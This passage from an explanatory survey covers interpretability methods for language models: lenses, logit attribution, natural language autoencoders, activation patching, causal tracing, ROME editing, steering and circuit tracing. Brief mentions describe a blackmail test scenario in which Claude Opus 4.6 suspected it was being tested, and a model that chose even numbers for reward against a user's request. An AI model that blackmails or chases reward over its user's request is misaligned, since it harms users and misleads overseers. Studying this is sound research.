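The vector stands in for the average of what later layers add, and the matrix converts layer $\ell$'s format into the one that the unembedding expects. The model's own weights stay fixed during training. The objective is to match its final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \parallel \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big)\right]$$

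The map is trained to match the model's prediction rather than the correct next token, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX-20B, Pythia, OPT and BLOOM. It was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better in all these model families. Maps trained on LLaMA-13B worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

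A trained map could still base its predictions on information the model doesn't use. For example, the stream might contain a trace of the text's genre that no later layer uses. The lens could learn to predict the next token from that trace, and its output would then reveal little about how the model reaches its own prediction. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the stream that most influence the tuned lens and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. This is good evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar information, but it doesn't show that the top token at layer 10 corresponds to a step in the model's computation.

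### Direct logit attribution

A lens shows the total in the stream at one layer, but not what each component contributed to it. To see those contributions, researchers use direct logit attribution, which is the breakdown of the logits given earlier, with one term for the embedding and one for each component. They usually calculate it for the difference between two answers' logits, to show how far each component favors one answer over the other.

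This example uses the Colosseum prompt, with "Rome" and "Paris" as the two answers. Let $u$ be the unembedding vector for "Rome" minus the one for "Paris", let $c_k$ be the output of component $k$, and suppose the final normalization divides its input by 4. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Component | $u \cdot c_k$ | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.2 | 0.05 |
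| Attention head A | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| Attention head B | −1.0 | −0.25 |
| One MLP | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| Everything else | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Total | 8.0 | 2.00 |

The logit of "Rome" is 2 higher than that of "Paris". The MLP contributes more than half of this difference, while head B slightly reduces it.

The split depends on freezing the normalization's divisor. Centering the vector and multiplying it by learned constants both work on each term separately, but the model calculates the divisor from the whole vector, so it depends on all the components at once. With the divisor held at 4, its value in this run, the contributions add up exactly to 2.00.

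The contributions in the table are exact only as a description of that run. According to the table, the difference without the MLP would be 0.75. But removing the MLP's output would also change the length of the vector. If the divisor fell from 4 to 3, the true difference would be 3.0 / 3, or 1.0, even if no later component used the MLP's output. The table also gives a contribution of zero to any component that writes at right angles to $u$, although such a component can lengthen the vector and so reduce the difference between the two logits. Finally, the table leaves out indirect effects through later components.

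The same trick can cover the whole network. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) holds the nonlinear steps at their values for one input, which turns the computation of a model such as Llama 3.2 3B into a linear map that reproduces the prediction exactly. The map is valid only for that input, so it can't be used to interpret activations in general.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens makes the opposite trade-off, giving up exactness on any one prompt for a single map that works on all of them. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) to find concepts that a model is primed to output at some point, whether or not they come next.

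If one changes an intermediate vector slightly, the final vectors at that position and at later ones change too. A Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of each such change. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it for 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each and averaged over texts, over positions $t$, and over the same and later positions $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

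The averaging is meant to cancel the effects a concept has only in particular texts and keep its general tendency to make the model output a certain word. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They numbered layers by depth, from 0 for the first to 100 for the last. One prompt required the model to identify Mars before it could give the planet's color.

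| Depth | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 38 to 58 | fragments such as "vah" | red | color |
| Above 58 | Mars, then red | red | Mars, then red |
| Last few layers | red | red | red |

The tuned lens gives the right answer from layer 38 on and never ranks "Mars" first, because its map is trained to match the final output. The map picks up early signs of what kind of token the answer will be and ranks the most likely token of that kind first. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the vector $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. This changes how the 2023 results should be interpreted. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens was the best predictor of Sonnet 4.5's next token at every depth and the least useful for finding intermediate steps. The Jacobian lens was the worst predictor of the next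 token through most of the network.

Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model must infer a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Of the methods compared, the Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and large on others, such as arithmetic with several operations. The comparison somewhat favors the Jacobian lens because the team designed both the lens and the test, and every hidden concept was a single token. Gurnee and colleagues also say the logit lens remains very useful in practice.

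Researchers then tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, so they could swap the amounts of two tokens and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

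Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. This is evidence against the objection that the direction for "spider" may already contain a bit of "8", so that the animal swap changes the answer directly. If it did, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

Most of the failed swaps were those where the original concept had been weak in the lens. Some of these concepts may lack a single-token name. In one transcript about blackmail, the lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext". A variant with directions for about 12,700 whole words recovered "blackmail", but it sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The readings are only lists of words, so one containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. The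 researchers couldn't make sense of the top tokens at some positions. Nearly all the readings in the first third of the network were noise, and the researchers don't know whether this reflects the model itself or a failure of the lens.

The "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the concepts in the lens play a similar functional role, but take no position on whether the model has experiences. Their code is public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This falls well short of independently repeating the main experiments, which used Anthropic's own models.

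### Turning an activation into text

Unlike these lenses, which all produce lists of single tokens, Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders produce a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study and has to produce the original activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely match the original activation, and the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions.

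The score is the fraction of variance explained. With $h$ for the activation, $\hat{h}$ for the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ for the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The verbalizer writes nonsense at first because its training never included an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a model would be attending to at the end of a passage. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

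The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions repeatedly included the claim that the user's first language was Russian, well before the response began. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with answers still in the original language.

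To test whether a description captures something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In that description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When they added the difference strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

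The added vector might also have only made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the description to say that even numbers brought a penalty, odd answers increased more than they did after adding a random vector. The edit contained no odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something about the reward that the model used to choose its answer. However, the original behavior depends on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

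The descriptions also contain many invented details. For the carrot poem, some quoted an introductory line that was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims against the text. A substantial share were false, and further training did not reduce that share. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method. These checks cover only claims about the prompt, since claims about what the model was considering can't be checked against the text.

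In principle, the reconstruction score should discourage false claims, because they shouldn't help rebuild the activation. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. The verbalizer might also encode information in its word choice that only the reconstructor can decode. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information appears to be in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

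*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a set of tests on Qwen2.5-7B, gives a stronger reason for doubt. The researchers replaced Claude's initial guesses with entirely implausible statements and then trained as usual. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A reconstructor can evidently learn to decode wrong statements if they are wrong in a consistent way. Paraphrasing would not necessarily expose this, because a false statement translated into French still makes the same false claim. The autoencoders were somewhat resistant to milder changes, such as irrelevant statements in the initial guesses. But the plausibility of the descriptions still depends heavily on those guesses, and a high reconstruction score is not evidence that a description is true.

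The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. A lens, by contrast, needs one matrix multiplication per layer before the unembedding.

### Readable and used information

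With any of these methods, a reading may show information that plays no part in what the model does next. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with short passages whose language is obvious but never named. For a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. When asked, Sonnet 4.5 now answered that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The reading had not shown which tasks the swap would affect. The model must have used some other representation of the language to write Spanish.

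Conversely, a model can use information that no reading shows. The part of an activation that the Jacobian lens describes never accounted for more than 10% of the activation's variance. Natural Language Autoencoders capture more but also miss things. In the blackmail scenario described earlier, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions of activations right next to such a remark did not include the suspicion.

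The clearest example involves text with lines of a fixed width, which a model has to continue by keeping track of how long each line is. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right place, yet the Jacobian lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped every number in the forties for the matching one in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. When they instead asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. The same swap changed that answer to 65. The model could therefore report the length when asked, and it used the length to place line breaks even when the lens showed no numbers. Someone who had looked only at the lens during the first task would have concluded that the model wasn't tracking the length.

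## Changing activations and measuring the effect on the output

Researchers cannot tell whether a model uses an activation just by reading it, so they change it and measure the effect on the output. The most common method is activation patching, which works even on activations that nobody can interpret.

### Activation patching in three runs

The Colosseum experiment by Lincroft and colleagues, described earlier, took three runs of the model. The source run, on the Eiffel Tower prompt, supplied the activation to copy. The target run, on the Colosseum prompt, gave the original answer, "Rome". The patched run repeated the target run but replaced the layer 20 state at "um" with the layer 20 state from "Tower", and the answer changed to "Paris". Both names end at the fifth token, so the words after them are at the same positions in both prompts.

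The patch left a lot of information about the Colosseum in place. The other three tokens of the name kept their original states, and the words after the name had already had 20 layers to take in information from "um". The answer still changed from "Rome", so in this run it must have depended mainly on what later layers read from that one position.

The inserted state was therefore sufficient to produce "Paris" in this context, but a patch at layer 15 or layer 30 might have worked just as well. To locate the information, researchers run a sweep, repeating the patch at every layer and position. A full sweep of a ten-token prompt in an 80-layer model takes 800 patched runs, although gradient-based approximations need much less computation. Researchers then repeat the sweep on many pairs of prompts.

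The choice of pair also determines what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give several ways to vary a prompt about the Colosseum:

| One prompt | Other prompt | What the patch can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Which landmark the prompt is about |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | The language of the prompt |
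| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Which fact about the landmark the prompt asks for |

The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts both require a city as the answer. If some component detects this, its output will be about the same in both runs, so patching it will change almost nothing even if the model can't answer without it.

### Measuring how much a patch recovers

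A changed answer shows only that the patch was strong enough to put a different token first. To measure partial effects, researchers usually take the logit difference $m$, which in this case is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and calculate the recovered fraction:

$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose the difference is −4 in the target run, 5 in the source run and 3.2 after patching. The patch recovers (3.2 + 4) / (5 + 4), or 0.8 of the gap. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's preference. Scores can fall below 0 or above 1.

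The score can mislead in two ways. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model can look like a partial success. If the damage left "Paris" and "Rome" with equal logits, the difference would be 0 and the recovered fraction would be 4/9, or 0.44, even though the patch had carried over nothing about the Eiffel Tower. Checking the two logits separately would reveal this. The score is also unreliable when the source and target runs barely differ, because dividing by a tiny gap makes a small change look large.

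*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of a full patching sweep. The researchers wrote 45 short Python functions and made two conflicting variants of each, one by changing a name or comment to contradict the code and the other by changing the code to contradict the name or comment. For instance, a function might refer to odd numbers but test for even ones. They asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict each function's output, and the models often followed the misleading words. The researchers then patched between matching and conflicting versions in both directions, at every layer and at every position from the first difference onward. To guard against tiny logit gaps, they repeated the analysis without pairs whose gap was below 0.1.

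| Position | Median of the best recovered fraction | Layer where it typically peaked |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | 1.01 | About 2 |
| A few tokens in between | 0.52 | 10 to 11 |
| The last position | 1.00 | 23 to 26 |

The high scores in the first and last rows are almost guaranteed, because patching the changed word before the first layer amounts to editing the prompt, and patching the last position after the final layer amounts to copying the source run's answer. The middle row is more informative, since it suggests that information about the conflict passes through a small number of intermediate tokens, often only one. But the score of 0.52 is somewhat inflated, because Abdelsalam and colleagues counted only tokens that scored at least 0.3 and used the best layer for each.

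### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers often want to know what happens without a component's contribution. To find out, they replace its output with another value, which is called ablation, and the result depends on the value they choose. In this invented example, a component's output along some direction is 8 on the prompt under study, 2 on a comparison prompt and 6 on average over a large amount of text.

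| Type of ablation | Inserted value | Change from the original 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −8 |
| Mean | 6 | −2 |
| Resample | 2 | −6 |

If the component adds about 6 on almost every text, later layers may depend on that amount. Zero ablation removes it, so it can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Mean ablation keeps it and removes only what is specific to the prompt, but an average of thousands of activations may be a vector that no single text produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) mentions well-known projects that used each method, and cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that both take the model too far from activations it could really have.

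Resample ablation replaces the component's value with its value from another input, so it is a form of activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it because the researcher controls what differs between the inputs, but it tests only that difference. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", resampling can find components that deal with who the person is, but it will miss components that help determine that the answer should be a country. Zero ablation might detect those. A claim that a component is important therefore means little unless the researcher says what replaced its value.

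### Restoring a component and removing it

Many experiments use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt, in which something important has changed. In denoising, researchers copy a component's clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the correct answer. In noising, they copy the component's corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the correct answer.

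The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of two components, A and B, that feed into a third. Both have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the model answers correctly only if the third component outputs 1.

| Rule for the third component | Restore A in the corrupted run | Remove A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0, so the answer stays wrong | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the answer becomes wrong |
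| A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the answer becomes correct | 0 OR 1 = 1, so the answer stays correct |

The results for B are the same. A researcher who only restores single components will miss both A and B under the AND rule, and one who only removes single components will miss both under the OR rule. In real models, a head that needs the output of an earlier head behaves like an AND. Backup heads, which partly take over when researchers ablate the head that normally does the job, behave like an OR.

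Restoring a late component can also hide the role of the earlier ones it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved value already includes the head's effect in the clean run. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. Removing each in turn would show that the model needs both.

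### Causal tracing of factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used restoration to look for where a model recalls facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they called the method causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

A clean prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle" as the answer. To corrupt it, Meng and colleagues left the text alone and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. They then restored the clean state at one layer and position at a time. The effect of a state $h$ is the amount by which restoring it raises the probability of the correct answer $o$:

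$$\text{indirect effect} = P(o \mid \text{noisy subject},\, h \text{ restored}) - P(o \mid \text{noisy subject})$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. States in late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected so close to the output, but the strong effect in the middle layers was new.

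Meng and colleagues then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the MLPs' effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. To test whether a restored state's effect depended on the MLPs, they restored the state but froze the MLPs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. This suggests that the early states matter because middle-layer MLPs process them. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention in later layers copies the facts to the end of the prompt.

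This evidence supports the earlier account of the Colosseum prompt, in which MLPs at "um" supply the city, much better than the readings did, but it describes an average. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Many of the strongest effects were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range the averages had suggested. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also found that many individual facts do not show the average pattern.

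### How the corruption and the metric change the result

The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the MLP experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of facts. They compared adding noise with replacing the subject, for example changing the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

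Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise pushes the model into states unlike any it had in training. They looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had found attention heads that attend to the correct name, "Mary", and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the second "John" was changed to "Mary", they switched to "John", which was now correct. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21.

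Other heads normally control where the copying heads attend. Restoring those controlling heads recovered all of the logit difference after replacement (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise seems to have damaged more than the information the researchers wanted to remove. This result comes from only one task, and Zhang and Nanda don't claim that results obtained with noise are false. Replacement gave a sharper peak than noise on some arithmetic problems.

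They also questioned how precisely causal tracing locates a fact. Meng and colleagues had restored the MLPs of several neighboring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For groups of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. A joint peak therefore describes the whole group rather than the layer at its center. Several layers may do something together that none can do alone, or restoring the whole group may keep corrupted information from getting back in.

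The choice of metric also affects the results. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the subject's last token and, separately, at its middle tokens. This table gives the ratio between the two totals.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When researchers add noise and measure the logit difference, the last token no longer has the largest effect. Much of its apparent importance depends on measuring probability, as Meng and colleagues did.

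Measuring effects by the change in probability exaggerates some of them, because probability does not rise evenly with the logits. If only two answers are possible, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 increases the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.12, while raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. A component that always adds 2 to the difference would look over four times as important in the second case.

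Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Using probability, they found only one of the two known heads that suppress the correct name, while the logit difference detected both. They recommend replacement and the logit difference where possible. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, but advise calculating several metrics because doing so takes little extra work.

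### Does the location of a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the model's weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps a key vector to a value vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes the key $k_*$ from the MLP's neuron activations at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several preceding texts. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to

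$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the effect on other stored facts small. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard editing benchmark. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for the idea that middle-layer MLPs store facts.

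If that reasoning is right, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing locates the fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on their 652 facts. They applied ROME at nine layers of GPT-J and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the maximum possible increase. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 in layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most other layers.

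The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so knowing where tracing had located a fact added almost nothing.

These percentages need careful interpretation because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer is probably just the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, other measures of success, GPT-2 XL and a second set of facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model give the correct answer despite noise added to the subject. The last task is almost the same as causal tracing, but even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

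Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while an edit only has to override that information somewhere. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh the contributions of many others. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, but it doesn't show that the tracing results were wrong. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLPs at the subject's last token.

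*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* also questions whether ROME changes a fact at all. A model that had learned that Rome is the capital of Canada should give consistent answers when the statement is reversed or a word is replaced by a synonym. After edits with ROME, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B did much worse on such tests than on the edited statement. ROME seems to change the link between particular words more than the model's knowledge of the subject.

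### Adding a direction to activations

Patching a whole state carries over everything the source run computed at that place. To test a single property, researchers can add a vector $v$ to the activation instead, with a strength $\alpha$ that they choose:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A simple way to find a steering vector $v$ is to average the activations for each of two groups of texts and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can also take directions from the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

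Marks and Tegmark (2024) used steering to study whether LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) described the procedure and reproduced part of it in *MURANO*. They recorded layer 14 activations at the last token of true and false statements about cities, including negated statements, and subtracted the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones to get a steering vector. They tested the vector on statements about translations between Spanish and English, adding it to the activations for false statements and subtracting it from those for true ones, in layers 8 to 14 at two positions around the final period.

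The outcome was the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The normalized effect is the share of the original gap in this outcome between true and false statements that the intervention closed. A score of 1 would mean that the intervention raised the outcome for false statements to the original level for true ones, or the reverse.

| Intervention | Marks and Tegmark | Reproduction |
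|---|---|---|
| Add the vector to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Subtract the vector from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A vector calculated from statements about cities worked on translations, so it must capture something more general than geography. It also cannot simply record whether a city and a country belong together, because the statements included negated ones such as "Paris is not in Italy", which is true but pairs a city with the wrong country. But the vector might still capture another property that the true statements share, such as being widely believed.

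The reproduction makes a coding error in the original study unlikely. But it used the same model and the same kind of data, so it doesn't show that the result holds for newer models. The reproduction matched the original less closely in a separate comparison of classifiers that only read the activations, where accuracy differed by as much as 10.5 percentage points.

### When patching a direction creates an illusion

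Adding a vector has the drawback that the researcher chooses its strength, and a large enough $\alpha$ can produce an activation unlike any the model normally has. Subspace patching takes the amount from a source run instead. For a direction $v$ of length 1, it replaces only the part of the activation that lies along $v$:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \left(v^\top h_{\text{source}} - v^\top h_{\text{target}}\right) v$$

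Distributed alignment search, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes, uses gradient descent to look for directions along which patching the activations changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a patch can produce the predicted change even when the model does not normally use the direction.

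Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. Unit $h_1$ equals the input but has no connection to the output. Unit $h_2$ is always 0 but connects to the output with weight 2. Unit $h_3$ equals the input and connects to the output with weight 1, so it alone determines the output. Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, and let $v$ point equally along $h_1$ and $h_2$.

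| What the researcher patches | $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ | Output, $2h_2 + h_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ completely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Only the part along $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along $v$ works as well as patching $h_3$, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ affects the output on any real input. The two runs differ in $h_1$, and the patch adds half of that difference to $h_2$, which activates a normally dormant connection.

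A researcher could not detect the problem from the size of the change. The patch moves the hidden state by about 2.8, while the states for the two real inputs are about 5.7 apart. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction can never move the state further than a full patch would.

Makelov and colleagues suggest splitting $v$ into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, then patching only along the part that can. In the example, this means patching only $h_2$, which changes nothing because $h_2$ is 0 in both runs. If the effect disappears, as it does here, it was probably an illusion. If it stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion.

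They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Patching along one direction in an MLP's output reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the MLP's whole output increased it by 8%. This contrast is a reason to suspect that the direction's effect isn't genuine, but it is not proof. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place.

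In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that the definition includes intuitive and desirable explanations. Their test can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. Wu, Geiger and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but credit the original paper with advancing the field.

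Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a direction. A dormant connection is as good as any other for controlling the output, provided the intervention works reliably. The objection by Makelov and colleagues is stronger when the aim is to explain how the model produced a particular answer. A connection that was inactive in the original run cannot have contributed to that answer, however large its effect when a researcher activates it.

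## Tracing circuits, by hand and by automatic search

Patching one component can show that its output matters, but not which later components use it. Researchers looking for a circuit need to know both, because a circuit consists of components and the connections between them. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most closely studied examples, a circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names.

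### Path patching

Suppose that head A writes to the residual stream, and that head B and the unembedding both read from it. Ordinary activation patching of A changes what both of them receive. Path patching changes only what A sends to B. Wang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Run the source prompt and the target prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Run the target prompt again with A's output from the source run, while holding every other head at its saved target value. Record the input that B would now receive.
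3. Run the target prompt once more, replacing only B's input with the recorded one. Let everything after B compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 prevents A from influencing B through a third head. The MLPs still recompute, so an effect that counts as direct here may have passed through MLPs. The receiver can be a head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream. In the last case, the method measures A's direct effect on the logits.

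### The indirect object circuit

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next token is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates and 100 single-token first names. The source prompts use the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name appears twice and there is no correct answer.

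Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit was 3.56 higher than the other name's on average, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of only about 80%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the name beats every other token too.)

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, first patching the path from each of the model's 144 heads to the logits at the last position. Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) clearly pushed the output toward the correct name, while two others (10.7 and 11.10) pushed it away. In these labels, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.

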